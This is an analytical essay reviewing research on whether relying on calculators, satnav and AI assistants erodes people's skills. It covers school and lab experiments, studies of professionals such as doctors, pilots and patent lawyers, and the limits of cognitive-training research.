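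In 2003, Aimee Ellington pooled 54 studies of calculator use. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites her meta-analysis and another as evidence that calculators improved pupils' skills instead of eroding them. But Ellington's results depended on whether the tests allowed calculators. She found clear improvements when pupils could use them in both lessons and tests, which shows how well pupils performed with a calculator's help. When the tests ruled calculators out, the results were mixed, although she found no sign that calculators had held pupils back.

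These pupils mostly got calculators in addition to ordinary teaching, so they still did plenty of sums by hand. The results provide little evidence about children who have a calculator from the start and never practise without one.

Grade 4 may be different because children that age are typically still learning long multiplication and division. A calculator does the work the lesson is meant to teach, whereas a fifteen-year-old who uses one in algebra still has to set up the equation. The Grade 4 result could also be a fluke. But experiments with AI, which can set up the equation too, give some support to the idea that it matters which part of the work the tool does.

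### A chatbot that answers and a tutor that hints

Much of the early research on AI in education didn't test whether students had learned anything. In *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025) discuss a meta-analysis of 69 studies that found an average gain of 0.7 standard deviations. They think the gain probably reflects how well students performed with AI's help.

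Hamsa Bastani and colleagues also measured unaided performance in a trial of nearly 1,000 high-school pupils in Turkey, which they published in 2025. Some pupils practised mathematics without AI, some used a version of GPT-4 that would answer anything they asked, and some used a version that gave teacher-designed hints but not solutions. All the pupils then took an exam without AI.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) summarises the results. The unrestricted chatbot raised practice scores by 48 per cent, but pupils who had used it scored 17 per cent lower in the exam than those who had practised without AI. The hint-giving tutor raised practice scores by 127 per cent, and its users did about as well in the exam as pupils who had practised without AI. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought both versions had succeeded.

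*Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) reports that the pupils with the unrestricted chatbot didn't recognise that they were doing worse in the exam, and that most of their practice conversations included at least one request for a solution.

Pupils were assigned a version at random, so keener pupils can't have caused the difference by choosing the hints. But unlike the chatbot, the tutor both withheld answers and drew on the teachers' work, and the trial can't separate the effects of these two differences. Pupils who used the tutor also showed no learning benefit in the exam.

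### Programmers learning a new library

Adults can also fail to learn a skill when a tool does the work. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied 52 software developers, most of whom had been programming for at least seven years. None had used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it, and half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the full, correct code on request.

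Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI. The developers who had used AI averaged 50 per cent and the others 67, according to Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme supported the research. The largest gap was on questions about finding mistakes in code. The AI group had finished the coding task about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some of that group spent more than 30 per cent of the available time writing questions to the AI assistant.

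Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and concluded that developers without AI learned more because they ran into errors and had to fix them. This fits the quiz results. But the developers were told to finish as fast as they could, which gave those with AI little reason to study the code it wrote. Someone who expected to use the library for the next two years might have behaved differently.

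### A drop in skill or a drop in effort

Even a few minutes of using AI can lower people's scores once they stop using it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, each about 15 minutes long, with 1,222 participants in total. In two of them, people solved fraction problems such as 5/6 − 1/3, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar and some without. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems.

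In the first experiment, people who had lost the AI solved 57 per cent of these problems, compared with 74 per cent for those who never had it. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the earlier problems, and people with AI could meet this requirement by asking it for the answers. The researchers excluded 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 with AI, so the AI group probably kept more people who were bad at fractions.

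The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone without AI at the start. The gap shrank to six percentage points, 71 per cent against 77. In the third, which used reading comprehension questions, the gap was 13 points, 76 per cent against 89. Liu and colleagues also recorded how often people skipped a question. In the reading experiment, people who had lost the AI skipped 8 per cent of the questions, while the others skipped 1 per cent. In the second fraction experiment the rates were 10 and 7 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

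These people had learned fractions at school, and ten minutes with a chatbot is very unlikely to have made them forget. They may have been out of practice compared with the control group, who had just worked through eleven or twelve problems themselves. Or they may have stopped trying, since working out three-step fraction problems probably feels slow after ten minutes of instant answers, and they lost no money by skipping them.

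Skipped questions counted as unsolved, so skipping could explain part of the gap between people who had lost the AI and the control group. By a rough calculation, people who had lost the AI solved about 79 per cent of the questions they attempted in the second fraction experiment, against 83 per cent for the control group. In the reading experiment, the figures were about 83 and 90 per cent. Counting only attempted questions therefore narrows the gaps from six percentage points to about four, and from thirteen to about seven. This doesn't show how much of the gap comes from lost interest, because people also skip questions they can't do, and someone who has lost interest may type a careless answer instead of skipping.

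Researchers could help separate the effects of mood from those of missing practice by paying people for each correct answer, or by testing them again the next day. If the drop is mostly due to mood, it should shrink, whereas a night's sleep won't make up for missing practice. Liu and colleagues tested people only once, immediately after taking the AI away, and acknowledge that they can't say whether the effect lasts for hours or days. The results of Barcaui's surprise test, which students took 45 days after studying with ChatGPT, are harder to attribute to mood.

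### Students who learned more with AI

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) got the opposite result with an ordinary chatbot. They gave 211 Middlebury College students up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. Only students in some rooms could use ChatGPT or any other AI. All the students then answered five questions without help, and about a week later they answered ten more and wrote a second essay unaided.

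Students who had been free to use AI scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on the first test and 0.21 higher a week later. The later gain raised the average score from 5.0 correct answers out of ten to about 5.4. Their unaided essays also scored 0.24 standard deviations higher. About 30 per cent of the students who could use AI didn't, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

The result for the first test needs some caution because students with AI access broke its rules more often. Leaving out those who admitted it cuts the gain to 0.15. Nobody broke the rules on the test a week later, so the later gain is more trustworthy in that respect. But it is less certain statistically, because chance would produce a gap that large about one time in fifteen if AI made no difference.

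Both groups spent about 33 minutes on the task, but the students with AI spent less of that time writing and more reading and searching for information. They used ChatGPT mostly to explain concepts. The tests covered the topic, so within this one assignment the students had handed over some of the writing and reallocated the time to what the tests measured.

Because the experiment fixed the time students had, it also can't show how much they would learn if they could stop early. A student at home who finishes her essay in half the time may stop working, and Contractor and Reyes say their findings don't imply that students will learn more overall.

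In the physics trial that Riva and colleagues describe, 194 undergraduates learned more, and in less time, from an AI tutor than from a well-run active-learning class, in which students work on problems instead of mainly listening. Each student learned both ways in this crossover trial, so the researchers could compare students with themselves. A well-run class is a demanding comparison, and students should have learned less from the tutor if it merely replaced their thinking.

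But the tutor also followed active-learning principles, so its students presumably still had to do much of the physics themselves. The trial shows that AI can teach a subject well when it is designed to, but it is weaker evidence about the chatbots most students use.

Other studies also find that AI can help people learn. Across 14 of them, Contractor and Reyes calculate an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations, with a margin of error from 0.08 to 0.29. Many of those studies tested specially designed tutors, so the average better reflects what AI can do for learners than what it usually does. Some studies find no clear gain. In a randomised study of 117 university students, which Riva and colleagues summarise, ChatGPT improved essays but made no significant difference to how much students learned.

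### Homework before and after ChatGPT

Experiments last an hour or a term, but students have had chatbots for years. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) looked for long-term effects in ten years of records from ALEKS, McGraw Hill's mathematics platform. Because the records didn't show who used AI, the researchers compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require moving points and lines on an interactive graph.

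Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT came out, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27 per cent relative to graph problems. The fall was 31 per cent for high school students and 9 per cent for middle school students. Grade 5 students, who probably have less freedom to use chatbots, showed no detectable change. On a college placement test, students also sped up on word problems, but only when they were unsupervised. AI use seems to be the best explanation for these results.

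The evidence about learning is more limited. It comes from 6,698 answers to randomly assigned questions on supervised placement tests. The odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25 per cent relative to graph problems, with a margin of error from 2 to 44 per cent. If 60 per cent of students would otherwise have got a question right, a 25 per cent fall in the odds would reduce that to about 53 per cent.

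In unsupervised tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem rose by 85 per cent instead. Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI explains both the fall and the rise. But students could have produced the rise by pasting test questions into a chatbot, and the fall could have a separate cause, such as weaker reading among students whose schooling the pandemic had disrupted. The researchers also measured homework times in a different group of students from those who took the placement tests, so nobody knows whether students who rushed their homework did worse on the tests. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill.

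Despite these doubts, the records provide evidence that the experiments lack about how students use AI when they are free to use it as they like. Many seem to use it to get through their homework faster.

### Who does the step that builds the skill

These results conflict less when we consider which part of the task the AI did and whether the later test measured that part. The Turkish pupils let the chatbot solve problems and were then tested on solving problems. The developers let the AI write and correct code, and did worst on questions about correcting code. The Middlebury students let the AI explain things and do some of the writing, and were tested mostly on what they had read.

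If this account is right, AI should help most when the learner practises and the AI only comments. Fan describes a trial in which 968 people practised responding to others with empathy while an AI evaluated and guided them. They improved by about one standard deviation on most measures.

The same chatbot can help one student and harm another, because good explanations can make up for some lost practice but not for too much of it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a homework sheet has ten steps and a student learns one unit of skill from each step she does herself. If a chatbot does six of the steps, she learns four units instead of ten. If its explanations also double what she learns from each of the other four, she learns eight, which is still less than she would have learned alone. But if it does only two steps and doubles what she learns from the rest, she learns sixteen.

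Learners sometimes need help, because a beginner who can't see how to start gets no practice. In a semester-long trial with 329 students, also reported in Fan, the odds that students revised their work were about three times as high when the feedback told them what to change as when it only asked them to reflect. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, an experiment with 274 people, those who got mathematics help written by ChatGPT improved by 17 per cent, compared with less than 2 per cent for those who got no help.

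### What people chose and what chance decided

Several of the studies tested this account by comparing people who used the same AI differently. Shen and Tamkin found six patterns of use among their developers. Those who had AI write code and then questioned the AI until they understood the result averaged 86 per cent on the quiz. Those who delegated the work averaged 39 per cent, and those who kept asking the AI to fix their errors averaged 24 per cent and also took the longest. But only about 26 developers had AI, so some of these averages are based on just a few people.

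The Middlebury students who had ChatGPT do the work for them submitted essays 1.5 standard deviations better than those of students without AI, but a week later this advantage was gone. These students made up 9 per cent of the AI users, probably six or seven people.

The larger problem is that people chose how to use the AI. A student who asks for explanations may be more curious or more able than one who asks for answers, and so might have learned more anyway. The second fraction experiment in Liu and colleagues shows how much this can matter. People who mainly asked the AI for answers later solved 65 per cent of the problems, and those who asked for hints solved 76 per cent. But people who had access to the AI and said they never used it solved 89 per cent, compared with 77 per cent in the control group, which had no AI.

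Not using AI can't explain why they did better than other people who didn't use it either. They must have been better at fractions or more determined to begin with, although the groups did about equally well on the three easy problems at the start. This hidden difference of about twelve points is as large as the difference between people who asked for answers and people who asked for hints.

Experiments that randomly choose which people to steer towards one style of use avoid this problem. Contractor and Reyes identify six, including the comparison between the two versions of GPT-4 in Turkey. The methods ranged from structured prompts to requiring people to take notes. In four experiments, steering people towards doing more of the work themselves raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. In the other two, it made no clear difference. One of those two gave students written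 guidance, which led them to paste in fewer questions but didn't improve their exam results.

Fan points out that researchers can randomly assign a version of the tool but not how the learner uses it. A learner can click through hints without thinking, or study a finished answer closely.

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) tried to change how much help people took by varying the points deducted for it. They had 124 people put six objects in order according to a set of clues. Some could ask to reveal the position of one object, and lost either 0.1 or 0.18 points per request, when a solved puzzle earned one point. People made about 6.7 requests on average with the smaller deduction and 3.3 with the larger, though with so few people even a twofold difference could be chance.

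In a final round without help, all the groups placed about the same number of objects correctly. People who had previously had cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had had no help and 87 for those who had had expensive help. The slower times after cheap help are what one would expect if help replaced practice, but expensive help seems to have done no harm. People who spent more of the middle round working alone also improved more, but the number of requests they made didn't predict their improvement. Here, too, people had decided for themselves how long to think before asking.

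### Telling people how they use AI

Maier and colleagues ran a more direct test in August 2026, a fraction experiment with 704 people in Britain. While practising, 558 of them could use an AI assistant that gave guidance by default and complete answers only when explicitly asked. Half of these people, chosen at random, saw a short message after each problem about how they had used the assistant and what that meant for their practice. The message didn't tell them to use it less. If the account is right, feedback that led people to ask for fewer answers should also have raised their scores once the assistant was removed.

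Feedback cut the odds that someone asked for a complete answer by about half, and raised the odds of solving a problem in the final test by about half. In percentages the changes were modest, with final scores of about 66 per cent for people who got feedback and 60 per cent for those who had the assistant without it. The margin of error for the difference in scores just includes zero.

Some people, again chosen at random, could also earn more points by asking for less help. They used the assistant less, but they didn't do better in the test. According to Maier and colleagues, the points discouraged people from consulting the assistant in general, while the feedback mainly discouraged them from repeatedly asking for answers. This counts against the simpler idea that people learn more the less they use AI.

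The feedback may have worked only partly by preserving practice. It reduced requests for complete answers by only about five percentage points, or half a problem per person. Maier and colleagues found that people who requested answers on ten percentage points more of the problems had 32 per cent lower odds of solving a test problem. Even if the requests caused all of that difference, five points fewer would raise the odds by only about a fifth, less than half of the improvement seen with feedback. The rest could be due to chance, or people may have concentrated harder because they were told to watch their own understanding.

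Access to the assistant alone did no clear harm in this experiment. People who had it without feedback or extra points scored 62 per cent in the final test, and those who had practised without AI scored 65 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fewer than 40 per cent of the first group ever asked for a complete answer, whereas 61 per cent of the AI users in Liu and colleagues' second fraction experiment said they had used it mainly to get answers. Having to ask explicitly may have led some people to try the problem first.

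## Keeping a skill that a tool has taken over

Most adults learn to do a task without a tool before they start using one, so they have a skill they could lose. Researchers would ideally find out whether they lose it by testing the same people without the tool, before they start using it and again years later. Hardly any researchers have done this, and most of the evidence about drivers, pilots, doctors and lawyers comes from weaker comparisons.

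### Drivers who use satellite navigation

In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) tested 50 regular Montreal drivers in virtual mazes. In one maze, twelve paths led away from a central platform, with mountains, trees and pyramids in the distance. The drivers saw two neighbouring paths at a time and learned which one led to a hidden object. The researchers then paired the paths differently. Drivers who had learned "go left when you see the pyramids" now went wrong, but those who had learned where the path lay in relation to the landscape could still find the object.

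Drivers who had used satellite navigation for more hours over their lives did slightly worse on the first round of new pairs. They also noticed fewer landmarks in a second maze and drew poorer maps of it afterwards. These correlations were between −0.20 and −0.26, so satnav use accounted for at most about 7 per cent of the differences between drivers. In a sample of 50 people, a correlation of at least 0.22 in either direction would occur by chance about one time in eight, by the standard test. Dahmani and Bohbot counted such results as significant partly because they tested only for harm.

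Heavy users also learned both mazes about as quickly as light users. The maze task is close to the test of drivers in an unfamiliar town, and the result fits the view that satnav changes what people learn about a place without making them slower learners.

About three years later, 13 of the drivers came back. Those who had used satnav more in the meantime had declined more on the second round of new pairs (a correlation of −0.68) and on map drawing (−0.52). These correlations are large, but they come from 13 people and an unplanned follow-up. They also don't match the results of the first session very well. In that session, heavy users had done worse on the first round of new pairs but not clearly worse on the second. Over the three years, heavier use went with a decline on the second round but not the first.

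People with a poor sense of direction may simply use satnav more. Dahmani and Bohbot tried to rule this out by asking drivers to rate their own sense of direction, and found that heavy users rated theirs no lower. But the ratings were a poor guide to ability. Drivers who rated themselves highly learned the first maze faster, but did worse on the new pairs and no better in the second maze. Among the 13 drivers who returned, the margin of error for the correlation between satnav use and changes in these ratings ran from −0.92 to 0.98, so the true correlation could be almost anything.

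Topete, He and colleagues (2024) point out in *How is GPS used?* that both explanations could be right, since people who doubt their sense of direction may rely on satnav, get less practice and become worse still. In their research, weaker navigators reported depending on the device more, especially for turn-by-turn directions. But people most often used it for journey times and traffic, which local knowledge cannot supply. Hours of use are therefore a crude measure of how much practice people lose.

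Other studies have had conflicting results. Topete and colleagues describe one by Ishikawa, who found that people with more experience of in-car navigation found their way less efficiently, even after allowing for their sense of direction and spatial aptitude, though each person did only three trials. In *Does global positioning system-based navigation dependency make your sense of direction poor?*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2022) had 108 Chinese students memorise a building on a street map and find it again on a rotated one. Students who depended more on satnav were no slower or less accurate. They looked at slightly more points on the map before answering, but this link was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Yan and colleagues also cite a survey of 550 navigation-app users, in which frequent users gave much the same answers as others about how they find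 their way.

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) gives satnav as an example of a technology that has eroded people's skills. These studies don't establish that, because their results fit either a modest decline or none. To settle the question, researchers could ask a randomly chosen half of a few hundred regular users to switch off spoken directions for six months, then test everyone's navigation in an unfamiliar town.

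### What pilots keep and what they lose

Airline pilots learn to fly by hand before they spend their careers supervising an autopilot. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator, varying how much automation they could use. Although the pilots said they rarely practised scanning their instruments and handling the aircraft, these skills had held up better than their thinking, as in the evidence that Macnamara and colleagues relied on. The pilots lost track of their position and had trouble deciding what to do next. Those whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these mental tasks.

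Casner's team studied the pilots only after years of automation, so they couldn't measure how good the pilots had been before. But handling probably lasts longer than the thinking that goes with it, partly because pilots notice handling errors sooner. If the nose drops, the instruments show it at once and the pilot pulls back, so even a rusty pilot gets constant correction. A pilot who has misjudged the aeroplane's position may see nothing wrong for ten minutes.

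Working out a position also takes several steps, and forgetting one can make the answer wrong. If a pilot still gets each step of a ten-step procedure right 95 per cent of the time, the chance of getting all ten right is only about 60 per cent (0.95^10). Handling errors are easier to correct, because a pilot who pulls back slightly too far can ease off again.

Pilots still practise some skills when automation is flying the aeroplane. They look at their instruments on every flight, but they rarely have to work out where they are when a screen is showing them.

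Office procedures are also sequences of steps that people can forget. Lenharo describes Tapani Rinta-Kahila's 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade. When they lost the system, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. This is probably the closest real case to the bookkeeper and her calculator.

### Colonoscopy in Poland

During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel through a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI system can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera passes. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study of Polish doctors who had started using such a system and had all done at least 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the system arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, the rate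 was 22.4 per cent in the colonoscopies they did without the AI.

Riva and colleagues report that the study compared 795 colonoscopies before with 648 after. At the earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 184 of those 648 patients, but they found them in about 145. Allowing for the margin of error, the rate fell by roughly 1.5 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation, though the true fall could be small.

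If doctors had saved the AI system for difficult patients, the two groups examined without it would not be comparable. Riva and colleagues say only that the doctors had begun to use AI routinely, not how the clinics decided which patients to examine without it. According to Lenharo, the system was available on some days and not on others. Budzyń and colleagues also describe assignment by the date of the examination, so doctors could not choose which patients to examine with AI.

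But the colonoscopies weren't randomly assigned to the periods before and after the system arrived. Budzyń and colleagues allowed for patients' age and sex, but the patients may have differed in other ways. Venet Osmani, who studies clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, objected that the total number of colonoscopies had nearly doubled between the two periods, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. Riva and colleagues agree that the design can't establish that AI made the doctors less skilled.

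Even if AI was responsible, lack of practice is an unconvincing explanation. The doctors did 648 colonoscopies without AI in the second period, about four fifths as many as in the first. Someone who has done thousands is unlikely to forget in three months how to recognise adenomas, especially while still looking for them without AI every week.

The doctors may instead have begun to look less carefully. Lenharo quotes the researchers' suggestion that clinicians who are used to AI can become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they decide without it. A doctor used to seeing a box around each suspicious spot might half wait for it when the system is off. A missed adenoma is as bad for the patient whether the doctor lacked skill or attention, but the cause matters to the clinic because a reminder might restore attention by the next morning, whereas a lost skill would take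 practice to regain.

Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers, told Lenharo that more studies were needed to confirm the result. The most useful addition would be a group of clinics that didn't introduce AI during the same six months. If their detection rates also fell, something other than AI was lowering them.

### Patent lawyers

Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, compared patent lawyers with and without AI over the same three months. The study followed 133 lawyers at 11 American firms. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*, reports that a randomly chosen two thirds got an AI drafting assistant immediately and the rest had to wait until the study ended. The lawyers drafted patents from simulated inventors' material after 10 days and after 90. The people who marked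 the work didn't know who had used AI, as the researchers had planned in the trial's registration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*.

Nordqvist (2026), in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, reports that an AI assistant improved lawyers' patent drafts by 0.34 standard deviations after 10 days and 0.38 after 90. Lawyers with less than seven years' experience improved more than senior lawyers. At the end of the experiment, all the lawyers reviewed and corrected a patent application without AI. According to a Korean summary of the paper, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), senior lawyers who had used the assistant for three months scored 0.45 standard deviations higher than senior lawyers who hadn't. Junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average than those who hadn't.

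Autor told Lichtenberg that AI was "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer", because only lawyers who already understood the work well had become better at it. Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* adds that the juniors' scores spread out, with more strong and more weak results. Some juniors may have studied the assistant's drafts while others passed them on, though the scores alone can't show this.

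The result for juniors is much less certain than these summaries suggest. Only 24 of them did the unaided review, and just seven of those had worked without AI. By a rough calculation, the margin of error for the difference between the two groups is about 0.9 standard deviations either way. A trial this small could easily have missed a gain as large as the seniors', or an equally large loss. Also, 42 of the 133 lawyers didn't complete the whole programme. Google made the assistant, paid for the study and employed six of its seven authors.

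The senior lawyers clearly didn't get worse at reviewing, but they still did that part of the job themselves. A lawyer with an AI drafter presumably spends less time writing and more time reading and correcting drafts. Three months of that is good practice for correcting a draft without AI. These lawyers' reviewing scores don't show whether they could still write a patent from a blank page as well as before.

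### Support agents during outages

People can also learn from a tool and keep some of what they learn. Riva and colleagues describe an AI assistant introduced for 5,172 customer-support agents at one firm. The developers had trained the assistant on text from the firm's best agents. It suggested replies and links to technical documents while an agent chatted with a customer. *Generative AI at work* explains that agents could copy, edit or ignore the suggestions.

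With the assistant, agents resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour on average, and the least skilled resolved 30 per cent more. When the system went down, agents who had been using it kept part of that gain, presumably because they had learned some of the best agents' phrases and solutions from seeing them so often. Outages are a useful test of whether agents have learned something, because agents don't choose when they happen, but they are usually too short to show how much agents would remember after a year without the assistant.

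The most skilled agents gained little speed, and the quality of their work fell slightly. They had little to learn from an assistant trained on people like them, and they may sometimes have accepted suggestions worse than the replies they would have written. This decline in quality occurred while they were using the assistant, so it doesn't mean they had lost any skill.

The least experienced people gained most in the support centre, while in the law firms only the experienced ones clearly gained. The difference may lie in what each group had to learn. A support agent can memorise a good answer to a common problem and use it the next day. A junior lawyer who memorises a well-written patent claim, which defines what the patent protects, still has to judge whether it suits the next invention.

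### Cancer specialists who feel rusty

*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) cites a year-long study of cancer specialists as empirical evidence that AI gradually erodes expertise. In that study, *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026) followed 42 people, eight of them administrators, in a hospital system that had begun using AI to draft radiation treatment plans. Planning became 15 per cent faster and the plans improved slightly. But after some months a doctor with 16 years' experience told the researchers, "My intuition is rusting." By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists, the specialists who work out how to aim the radiation, said they had become slower at planning by hand.

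Almost all the evidence of lost skill consists of such statements from staff. In one workshop, the researchers asked "a couple of" dosimetrists to make a plan without AI, and the dosimetrists took longer than they used to. But Ehsan and colleagues call this an informal exercise and report no timings. They also didn't follow a similar hospital without AI for comparison. The staff discussed the effects of AI in five workshops over the year, which may have made them quicker to blame it when their work went slowly. But people often don't notice their skills declining, so their statements could also understate the loss.

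The study gives better evidence that experts practised less. The researchers watched a dosimetrist who used to make three or four candidate plans by hand and now often stopped after one or two, because the AI's plan looked good enough. Denton and colleagues present what were mostly the staff's fears and feelings as established fact, though it is reasonable to worry about where this leads.

Some of the staff had found ways to stay in practice. One made at least one plan a week without AI. A physicist ran a weekly bet in which colleagues predicted the AI's plan before seeing it, and the closest guess won a coffee. The bet takes very little time and makes people use their own judgement first. Nobody measured whether either habit worked.

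### What experience protects

Long experience doesn't seem to protect a whole skill. The Polish doctors had done thousands of colonoscopies and may still have become worse at noticing adenomas once a machine was detecting them too. The senior lawyers went on judging drafts and became better at it. A simple explanation is that experts keep the parts of a skill that the tool leaves to them. If so, the senior lawyers who used AI should do worse than their colleagues when they draft without it, even though they review better. This explanation rests on comparing different professions and tests, so it deserves little confidence until somebody checks it.

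Experience may help more with knowing when to distrust a tool. A senior doctor in the radiation study ignored the AI's plan for a patient with unusual anatomy, while less experienced staff sometimes had a false sense of security even with complex cases. The senior doctor had made such plans for years before the AI arrived and knew what a good one looked like. Someone who has only seen the AI's plans has nothing to compare them with. The advantage belongs to people who learned the work before the tool came, and it will disappear as they retire unless their successors also learn to do the work themselves.

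### Getting a skill back

The decay of a skill matters less if people can relearn it quickly. The oldest evidence is about memory. In 1885 the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus reported learning lists of meaningless syllables and timing himself as he relearned them later. After a day, he needed about a third less time than he had at first. After a month he still needed about a fifth less, so he had retained something of a list he could no longer recite. According to the Bjorks' theory, skills should also be faster to relearn than to learn the first time.

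None of the studies of drivers, pilots, endoscopists or radiation staff retrained the people who seemed to have got worse, so they don't show how large this saving is for people who have relied on a tool. The Polish clinics could have switched the AI off altogether and watched whether detection recovered. However, they would have needed about 800 colonoscopies in each period, or roughly three months' work at their earlier pace, to have a good chance of telling a detection rate of 28.4 per cent from one of 22.4. That could show that the doctors had recovered, but not whether it took one week or ten. Testing the doctors every few days on recorded colonoscopies with known adenomas would reveal much more about how quickly they recovered.

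Whether a skill is worth keeping in practice depends on how much notice a person gets before needing it. In the invented example of the bookkeeper's ten-hour week, she must practise arithmetic for four hours a week, or 208 a year, to keep her score at 80. If she stops for a year, it falls below 6. Getting back to 80 would then take nine to ten weeks of practising nothing else, or about 95 hours. It would take about 75 hours if she relearned in a fifth less time, as Ebbinghaus did. She would be better off if she stopped practising arithmetic and relearned it when needed, provided she needed it no more than once a year and knew more than two months ahead. Pilots get no notice that their instruments will fail, so they have to stay in practice however quickly they could relearn.

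## Whether losses spread to general mental abilities

A weaker working memory would matter much more to the bookkeeper than getting worse at long multiplication. Cash and colleagues expect people to lose skills they hand over to AI entirely, but think basic abilities may be more resilient. They have no long-term studies of AI users, so they argue mainly from research on attempts to make people more intelligent.

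### Attempts to train general ability

People with a large working memory also tend to be good at reasoning and mathematics. Psychologists therefore hoped that exercises that enlarged working memory would improve these abilities too, an example of far transfer. *Cognitive Training Does Not Enhance General Cognition* (Sala and Gobet, 2019) reviewed research on such exercises and on video games, music lessons, chess lessons and commercial brain training. People improved at what they practised and at similar tasks, but their general ability hardly changed.

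Much of the disagreement in this field came from the choice of comparison group. People who have spent weeks on a programme that is supposed to make them cleverer may try harder on the second test. Researchers can detect this by comparing them with people who spent the same weeks on another plausible activity, but not with people who did nothing. One meta-analysis found that a popular memory exercise, the n-back task, slightly improved reasoning. A reanalysis found that the benefit almost vanished in studies whose comparison groups did another activity. Sala and Gobet found the same pattern for music lessons. For chess, they knew of only four studies that used an alternative activity, and none found a significant benefit.

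von Bastian, Belleville and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanisms Underlying Training-Induced Cognitive Change*, explain the results by distinguishing capacity from efficiency. A weightlifter can lift more by growing muscle, which is like gaining capacity, or by learning to use leverage, which is like gaining efficiency. Similarly, someone who learns to group digits into familiar dates will remember longer numbers with the same working memory. The review found substantial evidence that training improves efficiency and relatively little that it increases capacity.

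Any one of these studies could easily have missed a real benefit. Von Bastian and colleagues calculate that a study with 30 people in each group, a typical size, has a 48 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect of half a standard deviation. For an effect of a fifth of a standard deviation, the chance is only about 12 per cent. Pooling many studies makes a real benefit easier to detect, and small studies that do report a benefit tend to exaggerate it, so pooled benefits this close to zero are fairly convincing.

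### From gains to losses

Even so, an ability that is hard to raise may be easy to lower. A farm labourer won't grow much muscle by adding ten minutes of exercise to a day in the fields, but will lose a good deal by spending a month in bed. Many training programmes have 10 to 20 sessions of 20 to 60 minutes each, or about 3 to 20 hours in all. The calculator removed four hours of arithmetic from the bookkeeper's ten-hour week, which adds up to more than 4,000 hours in twenty years. Because training studies add a little mental work to lives that already contain plenty, we can't infer from them what happens when a tool removes a lot of it.

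Suppose, for illustration, that a person's general ability settles at 100 × (1 − e^(−*h*/10)), where *h* is her weekly hours of demanding thought. At 40 hours, her ability is about 98. Five more hours would raise it to 99, a gain too small for any training study to detect. If a calculator replaced four of the 40 hours, her ability would fall to 97, which nobody would notice either. But if a tool left her with only ten hours, it would fall to 63. Nobody knows whether the real curve looks anything like this, but training studies can't rule it out because they only cover the flat part of the curve, where ability barely changes.

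Cash and colleagues could draw a better argument from the same studies. If people can practise one task for weeks without getting better at unrelated ones, it is hard to see how neglecting that task could make them worse at the others. This is a good reason to doubt that calculators or satnav weaken general ability. It is a weaker reason to doubt that AI does, because AI can take over many kinds of task at once.

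People might also keep their abilities but become less willing to use them. Cash and colleagues list the effect of AI on "our dispositions towards thinking" as an open question. Someone who gave up sooner on every hard problem would do worse at many unrelated tasks. The people who skipped reading questions after losing their AI assistant may have briefly shown this unwillingness.

### What a year of school does to test scores

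The strongest evidence against Cash and colleagues' view comes from schools, as they partly acknowledge. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, pooled 42 datasets with more than 600,000 participants and found that each extra year of education raises intelligence scores by roughly one to five points. Cleverer children tend to stay in education longer, so the researchers used only studies that tried to separate this tendency from the effect of education.

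Some of these studies compared people who had the same score as children but then spent different lengths of time in education. Each extra year was associated with 1.2 more points later in life. Other studies used changes in the law. In the 1960s, for example, Norway added two years of compulsory schooling at different times in different municipalities, so researchers could compare young men who had to stay on with others who could still leave. Studies of such reforms found an average gain of 2.1 points per extra year. A third group of studies compared children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school, who are almost the same age but a year apart in schooling, and found a gain of 5.2 points.

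The largest figure probably overstates the lasting effect. The children in the cut-off studies were about ten when they were tested, and Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no study that had followed such children into adulthood. The gain was also bigger on tests of material schools teach directly: 6.2 points, compared with 3.8 on other tests.

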